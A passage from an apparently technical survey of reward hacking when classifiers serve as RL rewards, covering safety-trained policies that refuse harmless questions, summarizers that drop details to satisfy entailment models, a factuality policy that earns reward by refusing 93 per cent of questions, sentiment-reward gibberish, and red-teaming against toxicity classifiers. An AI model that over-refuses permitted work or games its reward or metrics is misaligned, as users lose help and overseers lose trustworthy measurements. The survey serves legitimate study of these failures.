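The hybrid policy did much better, though how much safer it became depends on the judge. With thinking off, WildGuard rated 98.1 per cent of its replies safe, while Qwen3-235B rated 86.5 per cent safe. The two judges' ratings hardly differed for the guard-only policy because refusals are easy to classify. Replies that engage with a harmful request are harder to classify, and WildGuard may make some of the same mistakes as Qwen3Guard because both are guard models. The hybrid formula also mentions only unsafe text, so replies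 that Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial" may have escaped the penalty.

### Refusing to explain football

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) encountered the same failure with a different classifier in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They used OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its highest category score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. In early runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy only on harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off and the replies became much shorter.

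The policies also refused harmless questions. Asked "How do I shoot a goal in football?", one policy reasoned that it must not help anyone injure another player, then offered to talk about the rules instead. Another left its reasoning empty and apologized that it couldn't assist. Its earlier fine-tuning data had included some examples with empty reasoning, and reinforcement learning favored this pattern because it was the shortest way to produce a safe reply.

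Kim and colleagues fixed this by mixing in harmless prompts, with answers scored by a general preference model instead of the Moderation API. Half of these prompts were ordinary requests and half were innocent ones that sound dangerous. A policy trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the football question at length, though it gave some bad advice, such as aiming for the top of the crossbar. As the researchers raised the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 per cent, the policies resisted attacks better but refused more harmless requests and reasoned less. Developers therefore have to choose a balance between safety and usefulness when they set the mixture.

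*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that also process images. It uses the term "decision hacking" for when a policy exploits an asymmetric reward by refusing benign or ambiguous inputs. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) still describe excessive refusal as a common result of safety training. They too added harmless prompts to keep their policy from collapsing into refusals.

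### Summaries that lose their details

A summarizer can say less by leaving out individual details. Roit and colleagues studied this in 2023 with XSum, a dataset of 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence is used as the summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier research had found that only about 20 per cent of these summaries follow from the rest of the article. A model that imitates them therefore learns to add facts.

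The researchers first fine-tuned T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on these pairs. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the entailment reward a weight of 1 − α and a KL penalty a weight of α. The penalty kept the policy close to the starting model. They trained one policy with a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and another with a strong penalty (α = 0.2) and less random sampling. The articles were longer than the texts that entailment models usually handle, but the summaries were not, since each is a single sentence.

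With the weak anchor, the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9 to 94.7 per cent. Three human raters judged each of 100 summaries from each system, counting a summary as attributable only if the article supported all of it. The share they found attributable rose from 27.3 to 56.6 per cent, compared with only 31.3 per cent after training on data that the same entailment model had filtered.

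The improvement is real, because nobody had optimized the policy against the raters. Over-optimization can explain little of the gap between 94.7 and 56.6, since a gap of about 37 points existed before training and grew by less than two. The entailment model had been too lenient from the start, at least by the standard of raters who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Training removed nearly all the faults that the model could detect. Afterwards the model rejected about 5 per cent of summaries, while the raters rejected 43 per cent. Most summaries that still contained errors already received close to the maximum reward, so more training on that reward would have done little to remove the errors.

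Many of those errors were small additions. A majority of raters found fault with 39 of the 100 summaries from the weakly anchored policy, and 28 of these had added a detail such as a name, number or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The entailment model accepted most such additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that it drew on facts learned in training instead of relying on the article alone.

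They compared summaries of the same articles at successive stages of training to see how the policy was earning its reward. They inspected 60 cases from the strongly anchored policy in which the entailment model's decision had changed, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the new summary had dropped a detail. For example, two people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people who "have been arrested". In 13, the summary had become vaguer, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had "returned to Earth". In 16, it made a different claim, and in 8 it replaced one detail with another. The weakly anchored policy cut more, shortening its summaries from an average of 21.7 words to 17.7.

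The smallest model, T5-Base (220 million parameters), raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the originals, even though it had the same strong anchor. The two larger models in that comparison changed the length only slightly.

There is good evidence that the largest model's cuts were mostly improvements. Raters also judged conciseness and salience (roughly, whether a summary covers what matters), and the weakly anchored policy, which had cut the most, did best on both. Salience rose from 61.6 to 78.0 per cent and conciseness from 35.0 to 61.0 per cent. Many of the lost details were probably unsupported. XSum may also be an unusually favourable test, since a one-sentence summary contains little that can be cut and readers would notice at once if it were empty.

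The method also did better on automatic consistency scores than a model that other researchers had trained on human comparisons of summaries. On Reddit posts, the entailment model classified 99.4 per cent of its summaries as consistent, against 94.6 per cent of the other model's. The policy was trained with that score as its reward, so Q², a metric based on question answering, gives a better comparison, with scores of 77.6 and 74.2. The human-feedback model's summaries were ten words longer on average, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. This comparison had no human ratings, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred the shorter, higher-scoring summaries.

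### Factuality rewards for long answers

Later work moved from one-sentence summaries to answers of several paragraphs, where a policy can leave out far more. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used an existing evaluation method, VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and counts the claims that the evidence supports. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer consisting of one supported claim scores the same as an answer consisting of fifty.

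When they sampled ten answers to each question, kept the most precise and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the results, its precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Their reward for reinforcement learning was meant to prevent this loss:

r = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

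S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. The researchers trained separate policies with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. In the table, the win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
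|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Surprisingly, the precision term alone made answers more detailed. This may be partly because of the 1 added to its denominator to avoid division by zero. One correct claim out of one earns 0.5, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98, so a longer answer scores higher at equal accuracy. But the win rate fell because the policy gave less information about the question itself and more about related topics. In an early experiment, a policy that was asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then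 listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this problem worse, and rewarding relevance largely fixed it, though it returned when the detail term had ten times the weight.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the gain in both accuracy and detail. Their version of the method raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, but supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. They ran only about a tenth of the original training steps, so the full procedure may perform differently.

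The same study compared five factuality methods on one Llama model. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. FAITH's typical biography was three words long. The answers had already shrunk when the model was fine-tuned on short replies before reinforcement learning, so FAITH's reward was not the main cause. Still, anyone selecting models or outputs by precision would have chosen FAITH's.

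A metric's results can depend heavily on how it scores answers that contain no checkable claim. FAITH gave many such answers on a set of general factual instructions. Its average precision was 0.101 when Amatya and colleagues scored these answers as zero, and 0.781 when they excluded them.

KnowRL, another of the five methods, had a reward designed for its task, so borrowing can't explain its failures. For short factual questions it gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, attempting earns

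2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two-thirds. On hard questions, refusing therefore pays better. Four training runs ended with refusal rates between 97 and 100 per cent. A fifth run, which combined preliminary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2 per cent under the same reward. The incentive makes a collapse possible, but the course of training decides whether a policy finds it.

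The released version of KnowRL had apparently learned to earn reward by refusing to answer. On 500 factual questions, its refusal rate rose from 10.2 to 93.0 per cent, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent, because that measure excludes refusals.

### What the remedies can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty does little to prevent refusals, because the starting model already writes them. If the starting model refuses a fraction f of prompts, a policy that always refuses, in the same words as the starting model, has a KL divergence of log(1/f). For the untrained Qwen3-4B with thinking off, f was 0.129, so the divergence would be about 2. Kim and colleagues used a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, which makes the penalty 0.002 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Even with β at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.2, less than the 0.35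 that a policy WildGuard rates safe 65 per cent of the time would gain by being rated safe every time.

Anchoring a model to its starting model can discourage near-empty summaries, since a good summarizer rarely writes them. In the XSum experiment, the weak anchor (equivalent to a β of about 0.11) was enough for the largest model, but T5-Base degenerated despite a stronger one. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small starting model is a poor anchor because it assigns too much probability to uninformative summaries. If so, the penalty is least effective for small models, which most need it.

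Penalizing refusals targets the failure directly, but the penalty has to apply to the right prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) separates benign prompts from malicious ones in advance, which requires reliable labels. It gives no reward for refusing a benign prompt and counts refusing a malicious one as correct. Qwen's hybrid reward penalizes every refusal, even of a request for a weapon, and relies on a larger penalty for unsafe text to keep the policy from complying. The relative size of the penalties then matters a great deal. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained models to ask clarifying questions about risky requests. Its early experiments gave safety and over-refusal nearly equal weight, and the policy swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests until the researchers made safety dominate.

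A refusal penalty also needs a way to detect refusals, usually another classifier that the policy can exploit. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained models to stop revealing facts about a chosen subject while still discussing the wider topic. When the reward only checked that certain words were absent, a half-billion-parameter model refused or avoided the question in a median of 98 per cent of held-out tests across ten subjects. Adding a refusal penalty led some runs to produce boilerplate about AI policy, which the refusal classifier passed but an independent judge labelled as evasion.

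Rewarding what the output should contain has worked better than penalizing refusals alone. The reward can add a helpfulness score to the safety score, or require both at once. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) requires both, so unsafe content earns zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply earns little. A policy can still score well on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative, which earns more than an apology alone. For long factual answers, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a general preference score. It also penalizes excessive length. That penalty by itself would push the policy towards saying less, so the preference score has to protect useful detail.

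In the experiments by Balbastre and colleagues, the most successful reward came from a language model that checked whether answers were useful on the wider topic and left out the forbidden facts. At the median, policies trained on it gave such answers in about 98 per cent of tests or more and revealed the facts in 3 per cent or fewer. But the researchers had first fine-tuned these policies on examples of the desired behaviour. Without that fine-tuning, the seven-billion-parameter model learned nothing measurable from the same reward, because it hardly ever wrote an answer that would earn it.

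## Confidence read as degree

A sentiment classifier gives high scores only to text that contains signs of approval, so a policy can't get much reward by saying less. The reward encourages it to add more of those signs, and the policy may keep adding them long after the text is clearly positive.

The score is the probability that a label applies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 99 in 100 of the reviews that score 0.99 are positive. The score doesn't measure how positive they are. "I was glad I saw it" is mild praise, but it can score close to 1 because hardly anyone would call it negative. A rapturous review that opens with three ironic insults can score lower, even though its praise is stronger, because it is harder to classify.

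The training labels don't record degree. Ziegler and colleagues reduced their Amazon reviews to two categories, positive and negative, so reviews from a contented customer and an ecstatic one received the same label. In ordinary reviews, the classifier's score still tends to rise with the strength of the praise, because strong praise is usually less ambiguous. In the simplest text classifiers, each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so writing "superb" three times adds three times as much as writing it once. Neural classifiers are more complicated, but a policy can often raise their scores by repetition too.

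### Three reviews under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty described earlier, the policy that maximizes the objective has an exact form:

π*(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward r is the log-odds, exp(r) equals the odds, p/(1 − p). The formula then multiplies start(y) by those odds raised to the power 1/β.

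Suppose the starting model can write only three reviews of a film. One praises it with a reservation, one is plainly enthusiastic, and one is a string of superlatives the model hardly ever produces.

| Review | Starting share | Probability of "positive" | Odds | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise with a reservation | 60% | 0.90 | 9 | 11.8% | 1.0% | under 0.001% |
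| Plain enthusiasm | 39.9% | 0.99 | 99 | 86.1% | 78.9% | 3.7% |
| String of superlatives | 0.1% | 0.999 | 999 | 2.2% | 20.1% | 96.3% |

At β = 0.5, for example, the three numerators are 0.6 × 9² = 48.6, 0.399 × 99² = 3,911 and 0.001 × 999² = 998. The third is about 20 per cent of their sum.

All three reviews are very probably positive. Moving from plain enthusiasm to superlatives only reduces the chance of a wrong label from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a difference few readers would notice. Yet at β = 0.25 the policy writes almost only superlatives.

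When the reward is instead the probability itself, the superlatives make up 0.11 per cent of the output at β = 1 and 0.13 per cent at β = 0.25, while the review with a reservation still makes up 51 per cent even at β = 0.25. At that value, the gap between 0.99 and 0.999 multiplies the relative share of superlatives by only exp(0.009/0.25), or 1.04. This flattening of the reward near the top of the probability scale is called saturation.

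Saturation protects the policy only if β is large enough. At β = 0.001, the value Kim and colleagues used in their safety training, the superlatives would make up 95 per cent of the output. Their reward avoided this near the top because every reply with a harm score below 0.1 earned the same reward. Saturation also makes no difference to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, because log-odds and probabilities rank outputs identically. It doesn't help much when training divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group either, since that magnifies small differences again.

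The formula treats the classifier's confidence as a probability when the reward is log p and β is 1, because the multiplier is then p itself. By Bayes' rule, the optimal policy then has the same distribution as the starting model's positive reviews, assuming the classifier's probabilities are right. In the example, the review with a reservation keeps 58 per cent and the superlatives stay at 0.11 per cent. Korbak and colleagues interpret the general formula in the same way, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Lowering β to 0.5 squares p, which is equivalent to adding a second, independent classifier that gives the same result. Lowering it to 0.1 raises p to the tenth power, so the same classifier's result is counted ten times.

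### What sentiment rewards did to the text

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue book passages with no penalty. The published samples include six continuations of three different passages, and all six are the same gibberish, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The average log-odds reached about 8, so the classifier gave such text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. A policy trained with a bonus for unpredictable output wrote different gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and scored just as well.

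With the penalty restored, the text was coherent, but letting the policy move further from the starting model brought higher rewards and less natural writing. To check how far training had got, the researchers used the closed-form solution to estimate the optimal policy's reward, sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million continuations, the trained policy was still well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. A short run can therefore look safe at a value of β that would cause problems in a longer one.

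In a human test, labellers compared this policy's writing with that of a policy trained on 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. They preferred the second policy's writing for 77 per cent of 1,024 passages. In one story set in a hall with two hearths, the classifier-trained policy wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The other policy had the characters smile at each other. The first continuation resembles a hotel review, as one would expect given that the classifier was trained on product reviews. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, though, because the classifier had never been trained on fiction. The comparison also favoured the human-trained policy, since the same labelling service supplied that policy's training data and the final judgments.

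Later experiments used only film reviews, so the classifier and the policy dealt with the same kind of text. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, a course project at Brown University, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, with rewards from DistilBERT, a compact text classifier fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. The average sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80, even though nearly all the model's weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to their original values. A small change in weights can therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

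An average of 0.80 could mean that every review scored 0.80, or that four in five scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The average does not measure how favourable the reviews were in either case, though it is easy to misread as "80 per cent positive in tone".

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* by adding a held-out judge. Their policy, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, received the first ten tokens of a real positive review and wrote the rest. The reward was the unbounded score a DistilBERT classifier gave for "positive". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged whether each review was positive and whether a person had written it.

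| Source of the reviews | Average classifier score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Starting model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on real reviews | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0 | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Score matching | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

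Removing the penalty raised the classifier score from 2.52 to 2.96 but ruined the writing. The share of reviews judged positive stayed at 94 per cent, the same as for real reviews. One sample, meant to be a review of the horror film *Uzumaki*, calls it "beautifully, beautifully beautiful and beautifully, beautifully brilliant" and also describes it as funny and uplifting.

The judge gave only yes-or-no answers, so it couldn't have detected stronger praise. It also misclassified more than a quarter of the real reviews as machine-written. Small differences in the last column therefore mean little, but the drop from 74 to 9 per cent is far too large for the judge's errors to explain.

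### Matching the score of a real review

The last row of the table comes from a different reward, which Rita and colleagues call Reward Calibration from Demonstration. For each prompt x, it compares the classifier's score for the policy's review y with its score for the real review d that began with the same words:

reward = −(r(x, y) − r(x, d))²

If the real review scored 2, a policy review that scores 3 is penalized as much as one that scores 1. Piling up superlatives therefore doesn't raise the reward once the policy's review is as recognizably positive as the real one. The researchers used no KL penalty with this reward, and the judge still rated the policy's reviews as natural as the starting model's.

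A well-chosen KL penalty worked about as well as score matching. The policy with β = 0.1 did slightly better on both of the judge's questions, but finding that value required training with several. Score matching avoids that search but requires collecting a real example for every training prompt.

Matching a target score also doesn't control the text's other properties. In a second experiment, Rita and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human preferences. The policy's average score was 4.17, almost the same as the example summaries' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens and the examples 40. When the researchers also had the policy match the examples' length, its summaries averaged 39 tokens. Each property that matters needs its own target, unless the starting model already gets it right.

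### The wedding parties

People often illustrate over-optimization with an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a LessWrong post, retells it. While Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transitions were mostly reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

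The anecdote is thinly documented. *Mysteries of mode collapse* introduces it with "It was something like this" and gives no samples, scores or value of β. It also doesn't specify whether the reward model was an off-the-shelf review classifier or one trained on human preferences, and the 2019 study used both kinds. The team had tried only prompts from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

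The post's author also had to correct its main claim, which attributed the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Several sources had told the author that OpenAI did not train the model that way. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), could not reproduce the results in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Neither correction contradicts the wedding story, but that story remains a second-hand recollection.

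A birth or a homecoming can be as happy as a wedding, but a sentiment model may give weddings a higher probability of being positive, perhaps because writing about them is more uniformly cheerful. Suppose that wedding scenes score 1 higher in log-odds than other happy scenes. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes weddings exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common relative to those scenes as they were in the starting model. This small difference in confidence would make nearly every story end with a wedding.

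### Collapse with a perfect reward

Correcting how the classifier scores text about weddings would not restore variety by itself, because without a penalty even a perfect reward favours a single top-scoring text. If one birthday message were slightly better than all the others, the optimal policy would send it to everyone. The reward scores each message separately, so a message's score doesn't drop when the recipient's whole family has received the same one.

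Korbak and colleagues distinguish this collapse from reward hacking and from a failure to explore enough alternatives, because it would happen even to a policy that had tried every possible text. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that uses a single text every time. They cite reports that reward-maximizing systems for translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation produce less fluent or less varied output.

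Ties raise a further question, because one might expect training to leave equally good answers alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it doesn't. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of answers. The advantage a of an answer is its reward minus the policy's current average reward, and p is its current probability. For two answers i and j, training changes the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities at the rate

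pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose two good answers earn 1 each and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer earns 0 and has the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one pulls further ahead at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, although it is no better. Its larger lead then makes the next update more lopsided. The drift slows as the bad answer disappears, because the advantages of the good answers shrink towards zero.

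A KL penalty changes this conclusion more than Sinha and colleagues suggest when they describe it as merely opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning. In the closed-form policy, two outputs with the same reward have the same multiplier, so they keep their ratio from the starting model at any β above zero. Exact ties are therefore safe at the optimum, although a real training run may not reach it. The harder problem with a borrowed classifier is that equally good texts rarely get exactly equal scores. One review gets 0.99 and another 0.999 for reasons no reader would care about, and a small β turns that difference into a strong preference.

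The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in its group of samples. In the simplified model, the policy then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. The researchers tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Standard training put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for varied behaviour, while training with scaling covered all four. Scaling reduced the distance from the ideal distribution to about a ninth of the standard method's, but on a four-dimensional grid it reduced the distance by only about 30 per cent.

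Applying the method to free text would require a way to decide when two texts count as the same answer. If every sampled review is worded differently, each appears once in its group and the scaling changes nothing. Greater variety can also include unwanted outputs. In the example with three film reviews, with the probability as the reward and no KL penalty, proportional shares would be about 31, 34 and 35 per cent. The string of superlatives would rise from one review in a thousand to more than one in three.

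### Rewards that level off

Another approach is to limit the reward. With a reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't raise one output's probability relative to another's by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25, whereas log-odds rewards have no such limit.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this idea with reward models trained on human preferences. They trained Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the raw reward, the score kept rising, but past a certain level the trained model won fewer comparisons. Capping the reward and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 each reduced this problem.

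Their preferred method, Preference As Reward, compares each answer's score r with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

An answer that equals the reference earns 0.5. The reward rises fastest around that point and levels off towards 1, so training gets a strong signal at the start and gains little from extreme scores. In the main experiment, this method had the highest win rate at the end of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, it beat the alternatives by at least five percentage points. It also kept working through a second pass over the training data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking becomes unavoidable if training continues long enough, and they present the method as a way to give developers more time to stop.

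The results may not carry over to borrowed classifiers, where the choice of reference has a different effect. If r is a classifier's log-odds and r_ref is zero, the formula gives the probability p. If the reference is instead a clearly positive review with log-odds of 4, a new review with log-odds of 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998 but raises the centred reward from 0.5 to 0.88. The policy again gets noticeably more reward for making the classifier more confident about a clearly positive review, so centring restores much of the incentive that saturation had removed.

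## Scores on text unlike the training data

A classifier's scores are most reliable on text that resembles the labelled text it learned from. A classifier used as a reward signal usually has to score different text. Even before training against the classifier starts, a language model's output differs from the comments, reviews or sentence pairs that people labelled. This difference is the initial shift. Training then adds policy drift, as each update moves the policy towards high-scoring text that nobody has labelled.

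A developer can measure the initial shift before training by having people label a sample of the starting model's outputs. Policy drift is harder to measure because the text doesn't exist until training produces it.

### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is often a random part of the same collection that supplied the training data. Suppose that texts fall into several kinds. The classifier's error rate on a policy's output is then

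Σₖ (share of kind k in the output) × (error rate on kind k)

The test error rate has the same form but uses the test set's shares. A kind of text missing from the test set adds nothing to this rate, even if the classifier gets every example of it wrong. High test accuracy therefore doesn't limit the errors that either shift can cause.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. Each grid was a sequence of 81 digits. A small generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and supplied the rest. Its reward was a classifier's probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier had been trained on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in the digit 1.

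The classifier was 96.5 per cent accurate on its own test set. It wrongly passed only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. During reinforcement learning, the generator's average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than one in ten of its grids were valid, rather than the roughly four in five that this reward should have indicated.

The labels in this experiment were correct, unlike those in another of the study's experiments, where a few mislabelled grids misled the classifier. The rules of Sudoku also don't depend on the last digit. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. But the experiment probably combines the two shifts. Ordinary Sudokus can end in any digit, so a generator that had learned to complete them would have written unfamiliar grids from the start.

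A developer can measure the classifier's errors on the starting model's outputs to bound how often best-of-n sampling will return bad texts that the classifier passes. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so if 1 per cent of the starting model's outputs are such texts, best-of-16 will return them at most 16 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent error rate on forum comments can't be used for this calculation, because the model may often write things that never appear in a forum. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become, so even an error rate measured on the starting model's outputs becomes less informative as the policy drifts.

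### Chatbot queries and model-written text

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested toxicity classifiers built for social media on inputs they had labelled from a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, 90.9 per cent of the inputs Perspective flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 2.7 per cent of the toxic inputs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 11.7 per cent of them. People on social media tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic input can look like a polite request.

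The researchers then trained the same small language model separately on several datasets and tested each version on the chatbot inputs. F1 was 28.4 after training on Jigsaw's comments, 42.7 after training on a mixture of six earlier datasets, and 72.1 after training on about 5,000 examples from ToxicChat. Some of this gain may come from learning the annotators' definition of toxicity rather than the style of the inputs.

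Perspective's labels had a recall of only 2.7 per cent, but its ranking of the inputs was much better. In a trial sample, Lin and colleagues could discard every input that scored below about 0.04 and lose only one of 48 toxic ones. Nearly all the toxic inputs scored below 0.7, but they still tended to score higher than harmless ones. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would have kept some of this information, while a reward based on the 0.7 threshold would have lost almost all of it. These results are for users' inputs, whereas a reward normally scores the model's replies.

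The evidence on text written by models is more favourable. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on text from six language models. The researchers asked the models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, sometimes with a jailbreak prompt that disabled the model's safeguards, and three annotators labelled the results. The table gives F1 scores for four of the detectors, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. LFTW is a Meta detector trained on human-written text.

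| Detector | Human posts | All model-written text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 |

All eight detectors did better on the model-written text than on posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Model-written text is therefore not necessarily harder to classify, though hate speech written on request may be more blatant than what people post.

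Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4 because more of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity (53 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-3.5). Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. The jailbreak prompts may also have encouraged the swearing.

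*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the study with some newer models. It concludes that the original findings hold overall, though bias in the datasets had made them look slightly stronger than they were. GPT-5-mini produced most of the labels, and it agreed with human labels on 87.6 per cent of a 900-text sample.

Both studies excluded replies in which the model refused to answer. In the original study, this removed 3,178 of 11,016 texts. In the replication, it removed 1,520 of the 1,836 texts from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The results are less informative about the text a detector will have to score when models refuse more often.

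### Refusals that scored as hate speech

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. In automated red-teaming, developers train one model to find prompts that draw harmful replies from another, so they can fix the second model before release. The reward is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, so training here rewards high toxicity scores instead of low ones.

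When the researchers used LFTW as the reward for testing Llama 2, a chatbot with safety training, the policy earned high rewards without getting toxic replies. In the four examples they published, Llama 2 politely refused, but LFTW gave its replies toxicity scores from 0.72 to 0.96. Llama Guard, which was built for conversations with AI systems, scored the same replies between 0.00 and 0.02.

A refusal often names the harm it declines to help with, and those words may have raised LFTW's score. LFTW also received the prompt with the reply, so the wording of the request may have raised the score too. In either case, the error doesn't depend on policy drift in the scored text, because the chatbot that wrote the refusals was not being trained at that stage. LFTW would have scored them wrongly from the start, but the error mattered because training found prompts that reliably triggered it.

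Lee and colleagues reported that using Llama Guard as the reward reduced the problem, and they kept LFTW only for two older models without safety training. But four chosen examples don't give an error rate, and Llama Guard was both the reward and the judge in the main experiments, so its own mistakes would have gone unnoticed. The comparison is still useful because LFTW was among the three best detectors on HateBench, with an F1 of 0.825, and that test contained no refusals.

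### Translations and summaries that nobody had rated

BLEURT is a learned metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a human reference. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses it to illustrate how metrics become rewards. Researchers introduced BLEURT in 2020, evaluated it in a WMT metrics contest, and later tried it as a reward model. Pang and colleagues used a small version to train a German-to-English translator. This is the only one of their three experiments on covariate shift that used an off-the-shelf reward. For the other two, they trained the Sudoku classifier and another that judged summaries specifically for those tasks.

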